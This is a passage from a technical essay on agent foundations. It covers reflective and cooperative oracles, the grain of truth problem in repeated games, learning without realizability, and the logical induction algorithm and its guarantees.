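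Garrabrant's remedy ignores parties that a game doesn't depend on. One machine depends on another if it queries the oracle about it, directly or through a chain of other machines. *Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*, another post in the series, counts a change as an improvement for a player if that player gains, nobody the player depends on loses, and everyone who does not depend on the player acts as before. The prisoners do not depend on the spectator, so moving them both to full cooperation is an improvement even though the spectator loses.

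With finitely many players, an outcome that allows no such improvement always exists. The proof starts with a group of players who depend only on each other, picks a Pareto optimum for that group, holds it fixed, and moves on to the players who depend on the group. The argument can fail for infinitely many players, because a chain of dependence may have no beginning. In the post's example, a line of players stretches back forever, and each wants to output 1 as often as possible. Each player must output 1 with half the probability of the player before, unless that probability is zero, in which case any probability is allowed. Whatever the players do, someone far enough back could do better by starting a new sequence of halving probabilities.

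Because there are infinitely many oracle machines, the series has to use a weaker guarantee, which also allows limits of optimal outcomes. In the example, this includes the outcome in which no player ever outputs 1, although all of them could do better.

Even with finitely many players, the rule does not always pick a unique outcome. In a modified coordination game, the first player gets 1 and the second 0.5 when both choose 1, and these payoffs are reversed when both choose 0. Both outcomes are Pareto optimal, and the second post says to pick arbitrarily in such cases. The post's own example has one prisoner that always cooperates and another that accepts any outcome where it cooperates no more often than its opponent. Every probability of cooperation for the second prisoner is then Pareto optimal. As that probability falls from 1 to 0, the second prisoner's payoff rises from 1 to 2 and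 the first's falls from 1 to −1.

Garrabrant calls the notion of dependence clunky, and a commenter on the third post showed that a negligible payoff can change what the rule accepts. In the commenter's example, the spectator has to give a ten-billionth of a unit of utility to one of the prisoners and can choose which. The prisoners now depend on the spectator, and the rule again accepts every shared probability of cooperation. The person who replied to the comment agreed and said the group had found no way to deal with this.

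*Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles*, a follow-up from January 2018, reports another difficulty. Its author had carried the existence proof over from players' strategies to oracles. The remaining step was to take any consistent outcome of a game and build a reflective oracle that produces it. This step required each player's strategy to vary continuously with the others' strategies. The author considers this by far the least realistic of the assumptions. In Matching Pennies, a player's best choice jumps from one side of the coin to the other as the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2. The assumption replaces the jump with a very fast but smooth change.

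The proof needs continuity because its fixed-point argument requires every mixture of two responses available to a player to be available as well. The oracle's freedom to randomise does not always supply these mixtures, as a counterexample in the post shows. Player A tosses a fair coin. Player B asks whether A's probability of heads is greater than 1/2, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability a. If the answer is 1, B asks again, so its three possible moves have probabilities a², a(1 − a) and 1 − a. Setting a to 1/2 gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and setting it to 1 gives 1, 0 and 0. An even mixture of the two would be 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25. No oracle can produce this mixture, because giving the first move probability 0.625 requires a to be about 0.79, and the second move then has probability 0.166.

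Garrabrant stopped work on the series so that a coauthor could write it up as a formal paper, and later said that he did not intend to resume the series. *Distributed Cooperation*, a related post, describes a procedure that reaches a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of the kind a cooperative oracle would produce, for any finite number of players and moves. This suggests that reaching the better equilibria does not require an oracle. Using a cooperative oracle strengthens the assumption of a shared oracle, because all players must share one that meets a further condition.

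The group had looked for an agent that would cooperate with its own copy under every reflective oracle and never lose anything to an opponent in expectation. The first requirement is easy to meet on its own. If an agent cooperates one percentage point more often than its opponent, up to a maximum of 100 per cent, the only consistent outcome against its copy is that both always cooperate. But against an opponent who cooperates half the time, the agent gets 0.49 and the opponent gets 0.52. Agents can therefore be designed so that the choice of oracle does not matter, at least in this game, but agents with this design can lose slightly to their opponents.

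### Game theory has the same problem

Defenders of the model can reply that classical game theory does not select an equilibrium either. It gives the same three equilibria for the coordination game, with no agreed way to choose among them. Fallenstein and colleagues set out to provide a foundation for that theory, and the two-way theorem shows that they reproduced its equilibria exactly.

Self-ratification, a related condition from the philosophy of decision theory, is equally permissive. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their definition to this condition, which James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss. An action ratifies itself if it is still the best one after the agent accounts for what choosing it reveals about the situation. Against an accurate predictor in Matching Pennies, tossing a coin passes this test but choosing heads does not. In the coordination game, however, choosing either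 0 or 1 is evidence that the other player foresaw the choice and made the same one, so both pass.

Game theorists also have trouble explaining how players reach any equilibrium at all. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that no rule for adjusting strategies over time can meet a few minimal conditions and lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game. They concluded that the concept is an incomplete description of how agents behave in the long run. Wyeth and colleagues similarly object that classical game theory assumes players will choose a Nash equilibrium without showing why they should learn to play any particular one. Like reflective oracles, logical induction, a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, allows several self-consistent outcomes, and so do later models of agents that predict themselves.

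The reply rebuts the claim that reflective oracles made equilibrium selection worse, but it is weaker as a defence of the oracle as a model of embedded agents. Fallenstein and colleagues did turn the players into ordinary programs. But a property of the oracle, rather than anything the agents do or observe, determines which equilibrium these programs play. A player in the classical theory can be unsure which equilibrium the others expect, and can hedge or try to find out. The 2015 agent is never in that position, because the oracle's answer already reflects the others' choices.

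## The 2016 grain of truth theorem and the assumption it keeps

The agents in the 2015 model have nothing to learn, because the oracle's answers already reflect the game and the other players' choices. Someone who plays the same opponent repeatedly usually doesn't know his strategy and has to infer it from his moves. If she reasons as a Bayesian, she can count on learning it only if it is among the strategies she considers possible, and he is trying to learn hers in the same way.

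### The problem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat one game forever. Each player knows her own payoffs, sees every move, and does what is best given her current beliefs about the others' strategies. They proved that if these beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players learn to predict the rest of the game accurately and end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

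Meulemans and colleagues divide this result into two steps. The players first reach a subjective equilibrium, in which each player acts almost optimally given her beliefs, and her beliefs are almost correct about the moves she will see. She may still be wrong about what would follow a move she never makes. A second theorem by Kalai and Lehrer connects this to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. Together, the two steps would explain how players reach an equilibrium, a question classical game theory leaves open, but only for players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth.

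Players can meet this condition trivially, without learning anything, for example if they are all certain from the start that the others will follow a particular Nash equilibrium, and they do. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies such that a player who gives every strategy in the class positive probability has a best response that is also in the class. Her best response has to be in the class because her opponent must learn to predict it. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is too large, because a prior can give positive probability to only countably many strategies.

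Leike and colleagues illustrate the problem with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each round has the same payoffs as the single-round game described earlier. Each strategy in their small class cooperates until a fixed round arrives or the opponent defects, and then defects for good. One strategy has no fixed round and defects only if the opponent does. A Bayesian player with a prior over this class cooperates until she thinks her opponent is likely enough to defect soon, and from then on she defects. Her own strategy is also in the class, so two such players have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

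The property fails if the class also includes Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a player thinks her opponent will defect from round 5 onwards with probability 0.7 and is playing Tit for Tat with probability 0.3. She values each round at 0.9 times the one before. Defecting in round 5 gains her 0.25 against either opponent (0.25 instead of 0, or 1 instead of 0.75). A Tit for Tat player would retaliate in round 6, which would lower her payoff by 0.75, but the expected loss is only 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.2, so she defects. If he cooperates in round 5, she knows he is playing Tit for Tat, and her best plan is to cooperate from round 6 onwards to win back his cooperation. No strategy in the enlarged class defects before the opponent does and later returns to cooperating, so her best response is outside the class.

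Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about. Before 2016, researchers knew only small toy classes with the required property.

### The theorem and its correction

Leike and colleagues' class contains everything oracle machines can compute with one fixed reflective oracle. It includes Tit for Tat and every other strategy that an ordinary program can run. To prove that it also includes Bayesian players whose priors are over the class, they had to show that an oracle machine can compute both a player's beliefs and her best response.

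The beliefs are a weighted average of the predictions of all oracle machines, with a positive weight for each. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities of machines that never halt, so an oracle machine can compute the average. The average also has a property called dominance, which means that it gives every sequence of events at least the probability that any machine in the class gives it, multiplied by that machine's prior weight.

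To compute the best response, an oracle machine has to compare the future rewards of different actions. Because rewards are bounded and later ones count for less, the machine can calculate each action's value to any precision by ignoring rewards after a distant enough round, but it can't tell whether two values are exactly equal. Leike and colleagues solve this with the comparison question from the 2015 model, which the oracle may answer either way when the actions tie. The best response is therefore also in the class, and each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow.

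Leike and colleagues said in the 2016 paper that convergence to equilibrium in repeated games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three people who wrote that paper, later concluded that it had not stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly. The 2016 paper focused on players who do not know the game, and it never constructed the class of strategies that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs.

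The 2025 version supplies this class and a single strategy in it, ζ, that dominates all the others. Each player models every opponent as ζ and plays a best response. Wyeth and colleagues prove that these beliefs meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so in any computable repeated game the players eventually play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues also correct the earlier claim that the players have to know their opponents are Bayesian. The proof does not bound how long convergence takes, and it still assumes that all the players share an oracle.

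In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future eventually choose each side about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic strategy that is at least as good as randomising, but that strategy may not be in the class. The proof's strategies use the oracle to compare the two sides, and the oracle randomises when they tie.

### Nachbar's impossibility result

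The theorem appears to conflict with earlier work by the economist John Nachbar. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considered players whose beliefs are suitably diverse. He proved that in many repeated games, each player who optimises against such beliefs chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain she would not play. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result. Wyeth and colleagues state it as four conditions that no class of strategies can satisfy together in games like Matching Pennies:

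- players can learn to predict any strategy in the class;
- the class still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of its moves;
- for every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever makes moves to which the first gives more than some minimum probability;
- every player has a nearly best response in the class.

The conflict arises roughly because the class contains both a deterministic strategy that imitates a player's best response in Matching Pennies and an opponent who works out the imitator's next move and always plays the side that beats it. The player has to be able to learn to predict this opponent, and once she can, she should win every round. But her strategy gives substantial probability to the imitator's moves, which all lose to this opponent, so it was not a best response.

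The reflective-oracle class fails the third condition, which Nachbar calls purity. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a strategy that no deterministic member of the class can imitate. With all the oracle machines numbered, the strategy queries the oracle in round t on whether machine t would play 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then plays the opposite of the move the answer indicates. Any deterministic strategy in the class is one of the numbered machines. If it is machine 12, the two strategies differ in round 12, because the first plays a move that machine 12 is certain not to make.

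The equilibrium strategies in Matching Pennies avoid the problem for a similar reason. An opponent can learn from the oracle that a player will choose heads with probability 1/2, but not which side she will choose.

Reflective oracles are not the only way around Nachbar's result. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that convergence to equilibrium requires only that players can learn optimal play, not every possible strategy. He shows that Bayesian learning is possible under this weaker requirement in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. Wyeth and colleagues leave open how central or unique reflective oracles are among the solutions to the grain of truth problem.

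### When the game is unknown

So far the players know the rules and payoffs and only have to learn about each other. If they must learn the game as well, a Bayesian player can act badly forever even though her beliefs contain a grain of truth.

Leike and colleagues again use Matching Pennies, but now neither player knows that this is the game. The first player, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails. The second always plays heads, so the first wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second wins 1/3. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but each has what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior, which gives a very high probability to worlds where any departure from the routine brings a reward of 0 forever.

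For example, suppose the second player gives probability 0.9 to such a world and 0.1 to one in which she could win every round by departing from her routine. Her expected payoff from departing is then at most 0.1 per round, while the routine earns 1/3. As long as she keeps to the routine, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative probabilities. She learns correctly what her routine earns but never learns that the threat is empty.

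Leike and colleagues therefore replace the Bayes-optimal strategy with Thompson sampling, which William Thompson published in 1933. The agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and does whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true. It keeps doing so until nearly all the future reward it cared about at the time of the pick has passed, then picks again. In the example, one pick in ten leads the second player to abandon her routine. When she does, no punishment follows, so she can reject the hypothesis that predicted it.

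The Thompson samplers are oracle machines, so the players have a grain of truth about each other. Leike and colleagues prove that for any ε above 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The result holds in every computable multiplayer game, including games that never repeat, and the players need not know at the start that they have opponents. Two Thompson samplers may not learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium.

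Thompson sampling also introduces a risk that the Bayesian player avoided, because an agent that tests a real threat may lose all future reward. The agent then counts as optimal, since the optimality result compares its expected reward only with the best it can still get. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* derives a limit on how fast an agent's total losses grow from this kind of optimality, but only for worlds in which agents can recover from their mistakes.

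Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior weights to add up to 1, since otherwise the agent may fail to pick any hypothesis. The usual simplicity weights add up to less than 1, so the proof does not cover them directly.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies the sampling idea without an oracle, to language-model agents that pick a hypothesis about an opponent's strategy and play the best response to that strategy. If the agents meet certain learning conditions, their play in repeated games comes close to a Nash equilibrium. A version of the result covers agents that must also learn their own payoffs.

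### What the theorem still assumes

The 2016 theorem shows that realizability can be consistent for players of equal computational power. Two players can each have a prior over the same large class of strategies, respond optimally to that prior, and both play strategies in the class. But the theorem still assumes that the true world, meaning the game together with the other players, is realizable. An oracle machine using the players' own oracle must be able to compute that world, and the prior must give it positive weight.

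The assumption that the true world is in the class looks harmless because the class is so large. It includes every world that an ordinary program can simulate, with or without an oracle in it. A defender can therefore argue that if the laws of physics are computable, the true world is among the agent's hypotheses.

Demski and Garrabrant object that a theory like AIXI's can define rationality only by making the agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. Their objection doesn't depend on the world being uncomputable. An embedded agent can't store even one complete and accurate model of its world, let alone a class that includes such a model and all its rivals. Realizability therefore normally fails for this agent, and enlarging the class doesn't help.

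The harm from this failure depends on the world. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability that no program can calculate. Solomonoff induction has no correct hypothesis about this coin, but its predicted probability for the next toss still approaches the true one, because it has hypotheses with probabilities arbitrarily close to it. At the other extreme, a world could calculate a predictor's forecast at every step and then produce the digit with the lower forecast probability. The predictor would do no better than chance, and if it always guessed the likelier digit, it would be wrong every time, although someone who knew the rule would always be right.

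### Learning when every hypothesis is false

One guarantee of Bayesian prediction holds whether or not any hypothesis is true. Suppose a forecaster loses log₂(1/p) bits whenever something happens to which she gave probability p. She loses 1 bit if she gave it probability 1/2, 2 bits if she gave it 1/4, and nothing if she was certain of it. Let h be a hypothesis with prior weight w, and let h(e) be the probability it gives to the entire sequence of events e. The Bayesian forecaster's probability for e, P(e), is a weighted sum over all her hypotheses, so it is at least w × h(e). Taking logarithms gives

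log₂(1/P(e)) ≤ log₂(1/h(e)) + log₂(1/w).

Her total loss therefore exceeds that of h by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence is. If h has a prior of 1/1024, the bound is 10 bits. Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts whom the forecaster trusts more each time they predict better than she does. By the time an expert with that prior has beaten her by 10 bits, she trusts that expert completely and copies its predictions.

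Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI's prior need not express a belief that the world is computable. The prior guarantees only that no computable predictor will ever do much better than AIXI. By the same reasoning, a Bayesian with a reflective oracle will never fall far behind any predictor that uses the same oracle, even if the world is outside its hypothesis class. But this guarantee is relative, so the Bayesian may still predict poorly if all its hypotheses do.

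For example, suppose a gambler considers two hypotheses equally likely, that a coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and that it does so 70 per cent of the time. The coin is in fact fair. Her loss never exceeds that of either hypothesis by more than 1 bit. But in the long run she loses about 0.126 bits per toss more than someone who knows that the coin is fair, and more data does not help. Demski and Garrabrant list five other things that can go wrong without realizability, and four of them show up in this example:

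- **Beliefs may never settle.** Each head multiplies the gambler's odds in favour of 70 per cent by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. Ten more heads than tails make the odds about 4,800 to 1. The lead keeps changing hands, so she swings between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other, forever.
- **Probabilities may be miscalibrated.** When she says that heads has a 70 per cent chance, it comes up half the time.
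- **Estimates of averages may be wrong.** She usually puts the long-run share of heads very close to 30 or 70 per cent, and it is 50.
- **Conclusions about hidden variables may be wrong.** If she thinks that one mint makes all the 30 per cent coins and another all the 70 per cent coins, she will usually be almost sure which mint made hers, although neither did.

Fifth, the agent may misidentify causes. Suppose ice-cream sales and drownings rise together because of hot weather, but an agent can only consider hypotheses in which one causes the other. It may predict drownings quite well from sales figures but wrongly expect that closing the ice-cream stalls would save lives.

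Mistakes of this kind matter most to an agent that must choose actions. The bounded-loss guarantee covers predictions of the agent's observations, but a good choice also depends on what its other actions would have led to. Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. One result holds by definition, since AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the world is drawn at random from its own prior. The other, for Thompson sampling, assumes that the true world is in the class. They say that nobody knows whether AIXI acts well without the assumption. The same question remains open for agents with a reflective oracle, although later work on partly true hypotheses recovers some guarantees.

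## Logical induction, 2016: beliefs without logical omniscience

A hypothesis helps a Bayesian only if she can work out what it predicts. It is mostly right to object that a reflective oracle makes this too easy by making its user logically omniscient. But the objection is imprecise, because the oracle's answers leave some facts of arithmetic unsettled.

### Computations that finish and computations that don't

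If a program stops, the oracle reports its output correctly, however long the program would take to run. The agent can ask whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, or ask about a digit whose position number is a million digits long, and the second answer takes the agent no more computation than the first.

The oracle is less constrained on programs that run forever. Suppose a program M searches all the proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and stops and outputs 1 if it finds a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, M never stops, and the definition that Wyeth and colleagues use lets the oracle treat M as outputting 1 with any probability.

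Suppose the agent asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle must answer 1 if M ever finds a contradiction, so an answer of 0 would show that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the oracle may also answer 1 when there is no contradiction, so that answer would leave the question open. A halting oracle would settle whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, whichever answer it gave.

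Rewriting the program so that it always stops does not help. Suppose M′ picks a whole number n at random, choosing 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, and checks whether the nth proof on the list ends in a contradiction. If it does, M′ outputs 1. If not, M′ tosses a fair coin and outputs the result. If there is a contradiction anywhere on the list, M′ outputs 1 with probability slightly above 1/2, so at threshold 1/2 the oracle must answer 1. If there is none, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way. The same freedom at the threshold made the oracle's answers about the liar machine consistent.

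The agent can still find out, for any number n, whether some proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, because that search finishes. It can also recognise every theorem. For any sentence, a program can search for a proof and a disproof at the same time, outputting 1 for a proof and 0 for a disproof. If either exists, the search stops and the oracle reports the result correctly. The agent can even form a complete and consistent set of opinions about arithmetic by going through all the sentences in order and adding each answer to the axioms before asking about the next. Some of these opinions may be false. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency, so the agent may come to believe that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

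An agent with a reflective oracle is therefore omniscient about every computation that finishes, including every successful search for a proof, but not about all of arithmetic. This limit only slightly weakens the objection, because most of the calculations that an embedded agent lacks the resources to run, such as a detailed simulation of its surroundings over the next hour, would finish.

### Why updating on proofs is not enough

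Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about such calculations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows this with the digit of π. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose it is true. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ" is also true. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if no one has calculated the digit.

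The usual argument for these laws has the same requirement. Under this argument, a person's probabilities are irrational if a bookmaker can offer her a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to her but together are certain to lose her money. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that she doesn't, so a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can win money from someone who hasn't.

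Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, proved that no computable assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic respects everything that Peano arithmetic proves. They require only that every theorem get probability 1, and that when two sentences provably can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true be the sum of their probabilities. A natural remedy is to start with computable probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule whenever someone proves a theorem, but the starting probabilities must then violate at least one of these conditions.

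The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could calculate the probabilities to any precision. A second program could then go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, adding either each sentence or its negation to a list. To choose between the two, it would calculate the probability of each together with everything already on the list, to more and more decimal places, and add the first one confirmed to have positive probability. This always succeeds eventually, because at least one of the two must have positive probability. The list never becomes contradictory, because a contradiction has probability 0, and it never omits a theorem, because the negation of a theorem also has probability 0. The second program would thus produce a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which is impossible by Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

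A computable reasoner's starting beliefs therefore conflict with some theorem. Updating on that theorem removes the conflict but leaves others, and the reasoner's beliefs may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss this problem for Solomonoff's simplicity prior. The probability this prior gives the first n axioms of Peano arithmetic falls to zero as n grows, so probabilities conditional on those axioms may not be well behaved in the limit.

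This is a failure of realizability, like that of the gambler with the fair coin. Bayesian beliefs are guaranteed to converge only if the prior gives the stream of evidence a positive probability, and here it gives the whole stream of theorems probability zero. Suppose a reasoner starts with a probability of 50 per cent for a sentence φ, and its prior makes the first theorem three times as likely if φ is true, the second nine times as likely if φ is false, the third nine times as likely if φ is true, and so on. The reasoner's probability for φ then swings between 75 and 25 per cent forever, even if none of the theorems has anything to do with φ.

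A reasoner can easily avoid the swings by giving every sentence probability 0 until a proof appears and 1 afterwards, but then it has no useful opinion about anything it has not yet proved. Until a program finishes, another reasoner might be certain both that the output will be 0 and that it will be 1. Both reasoners can end up with correct beliefs about the program, but an agent with limited time needs reasonable beliefs before then.

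*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives an example from games between programs that can read each other's source code. A program might cooperate only if it can prove that its opponent will. Its limited proof search either finds a proof or doesn't. When it meets an unfamiliar opponent, it may need to estimate how likely the opponent is to cooperate before any proof is available.

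### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea behind the Dutch book but limit the bookmaker's computing power. A reasoner who can't calculate everything will always lose some bets to someone who can, but she might still hope that nobody with modest computing power can win money from her forever.

"Logical Induction" models belief with a market in logical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and this price is her probability that the sentence is true. If she sets a price of 40 cents, she will buy or sell any number of shares at that price.

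A separate process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters. The reasoner must assign good prices to sentences well before the process reaches them.

Traders replace the bookmaker. A trader is a program that produces a set of orders each day, and the number of shares it buys or sells can depend on prices up to and including that day's. An efficient trader computes its orders for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A trader can make money without determining whether a sentence is true. For example, if φ costs less than "not not φ", it can buy φ and sell "not not φ", since both must pay the same.

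Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If both sentences turn out false, the trader loses the $5. If exactly one is true, its shares are worth $10 and the trader gains $5, and if both are true the trader gains $15. If the process then publishes the theorem "φ or ψ", the two sentences can't both be false, so the trader has gained at least $5 whichever sentence is true, even if neither is ever proved.

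If the prices stay where they are, the trader can buy another ten of each the next day and be sure of gaining at least $5 more. The most it can lose is the $5 it risked before the theorem appeared, and its gains have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. Each day, they value a trader's cash and shares under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out by simple Boolean logic. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

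A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion. The reasoner in the example fails it unless she raises her prices until φ and ψ together cost about $1 or more.

The criterion allows traders to win large amounts of money, but not unlimited amounts unless they also risk unlimited losses. Doubling the stake after every loss therefore doesn't count as exploitation if the losses could grow forever.

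### How the algorithm finds the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. The algorithm has to set prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit, even though there are infinitely many such traders and their orders depend on the prices.

The logical induction algorithm begins by listing the traders. Nobody can tell in general whether a program will stop in time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every possible time limit. If a program has not produced valid orders when its limit runs out, it trades nothing that day. The list therefore includes every efficient trader, and no entry can run forever.

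The algorithm then gives each trader a budget, because otherwise one trader's growing losses could offset another's growing gains when the algorithm adds their orders together. For every whole number b, it makes a copy of each trader and shrinks any order that could bring the copy's total losses above b dollars in a case that the published theorems still allow.

All these copies form a single firm. The kth trader on the list joins on day k, and the firm scales the orders of its copy with budget b by 1/2^(k+b). Together, the scaled copies can lose at most $2, because the sum of b/2^b over all whole numbers b is 2 and the sum of 1/2^k over all k is 1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 elsewhere, so it would also exploit the market. For the same reason, a Bayesian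 mixture never does much worse than its best hypothesis.

The algorithm therefore only has to set prices that this one firm can't exploit. It uses the firm's rule for turning the day's prices into orders to find prices at which the firm has nothing to gain. Suppose the firm trades shares in a single sentence. It buys one share if the price is 49 cents or less, sells one if the price is 51 cents or more, and changes its order smoothly in between. At 50 cents it does nothing, so 50 cents is a safe price. If it switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring every trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices.

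With many sentences, the algorithm uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so neither kind of trade can make a profit.

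A fixed-point argument also shows that reflective oracles exist, but no reflective oracle is computable. The market's prices can be computed because the firm trades in only finitely many sentences each day, and a small error in the prices does little harm. A program can try one set of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n. The firm's total gains then stay below $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

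### What follows from the criterion

The proofs of the main guarantees share a pattern. If the prices lacked some good property, a simple trader could repeatedly profit from the defect at limited risk, which the criterion rules out.

For example, the price of every sentence converges. Suppose the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60 cents, gaining at least 20 cents per round without ever owning more than one share. A logical inductor therefore cannot have the endless swings that can occur when a Bayesian updates on theorems.

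The limits of the prices are also coherent. The prices of theorems approach $1, the prices of sentences that the axioms refute approach $0, and if two sentences A and B are incompatible, the price of "A or B" approaches the sum of their prices. If the price of a theorem stayed below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after its proof appeared and gain at least 10 cents on each one. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, the limit of its price is strictly between $0 and $1.

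Coherence in the limit would be a modest achievement by itself, because it doesn't constrain probabilities before a proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues regard what they call timely learning as the main attraction. Suppose a very slow program takes a number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all values of n at once. For each n, running the program proves the statement "the output is 0, 1 or 2", but that proof may not appear until day 2^n. A logical inductor nevertheless gives the nth statement a probability close to 1 by day n, for all sufficiently large n.

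To see why, imagine a trader that buys one share of the current statement whenever the price is below 90 cents, waits for the proof, and then looks for another cheap statement. It gains at least 10 cents each time and never has more than one share at risk. Since the trader can't exploit the market, it must eventually run out of statements priced below 90 cents. The same reasoning applies to any other price below $1, and to any list of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however hard they are to prove.

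Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan often stated results without proof. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient program can find. If there is no quick way to predict certain distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give each of them a 10 per cent probability of being a 7 until it can calculate them. If it set the probability lower, a trader could profit on average by buying shares that each digit is a 7.

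Calibration is harder to guarantee. Suppose a series of sentences comes in blocks, each ten times as long as the last. Each block has its own hard-to-calculate digit, and its sentences are all true if the digit is even and all false if it is odd. A probability of 50 per cent is right for any one sentence, but after a long block of true sentences, a reasoner who always says 50 per cent will have been too low on most of the sentences so far. In such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues can prove only that the average probability keeps returning to the proportion of true sentences. If a trader can find out whether earlier sentences were true before the next prediction is due, they prove that the average error goes to zero.

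A logical inductor and a reflective oracle differ in how they handle the program M, which searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor gives a probability close to 1, by day n, to the claim that no proof of up to f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction. An oracle judges each such claim correctly and immediately. On whether M ever stops, the oracle's answer may be arbitrary, while the inductor's probability settles strictly between 0 and 1.

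A reasoner that assumed every theory to be consistent would also do well on those claims, but it would wrongly trust inconsistent theories whose shortest contradictions are extremely long. If a program can list such theories quickly, a logical inductor learns to distrust the nth one by day n, long before anyone could find the contradiction.

Logical inductors can also make predictions about the physical world if their language includes extra symbols that stand for observations and appear in no axiom. The limiting prices for these symbols dominate Solomonoff's prior and, unlike that prior, give positive probability to the set of complete extensions of Peano arithmetic.

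A logical inductor can also form accurate beliefs about its own prices, which matters for self-referential sentences and for agents that must predict their own choices.

### The price of computability

The algorithm is computable but impractical. To keep the traders within their budgets, it checks every combination of truth values for the sentences they have traded, and a hundred logically independent sentences have about 10^30 combinations. It also searches for prices by trial and error. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as abysmal and compare it with Solomonoff's theory, which is a standard for judging practical methods and was never meant to be run.

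Even with a faster algorithm, the guarantees would not specify when they take effect, because "by day n" means for all n after some unspecified point. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that, for any logical inductor, no computable function gives the time it will take to recognise a given theorem. With such a function, one could decide whether a sentence is a theorem by waiting that long and checking its price. If the price was still low, the sentence could not be a theorem. No program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic.

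A logical inductor also doesn't choose which questions to work on. The theory gives the mathematician with the very large number some guidance on how confident to be before she calculates whether it is prime, but no way to decide which calculation to do or to direct the inductor towards the question she cares about. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as an open problem.

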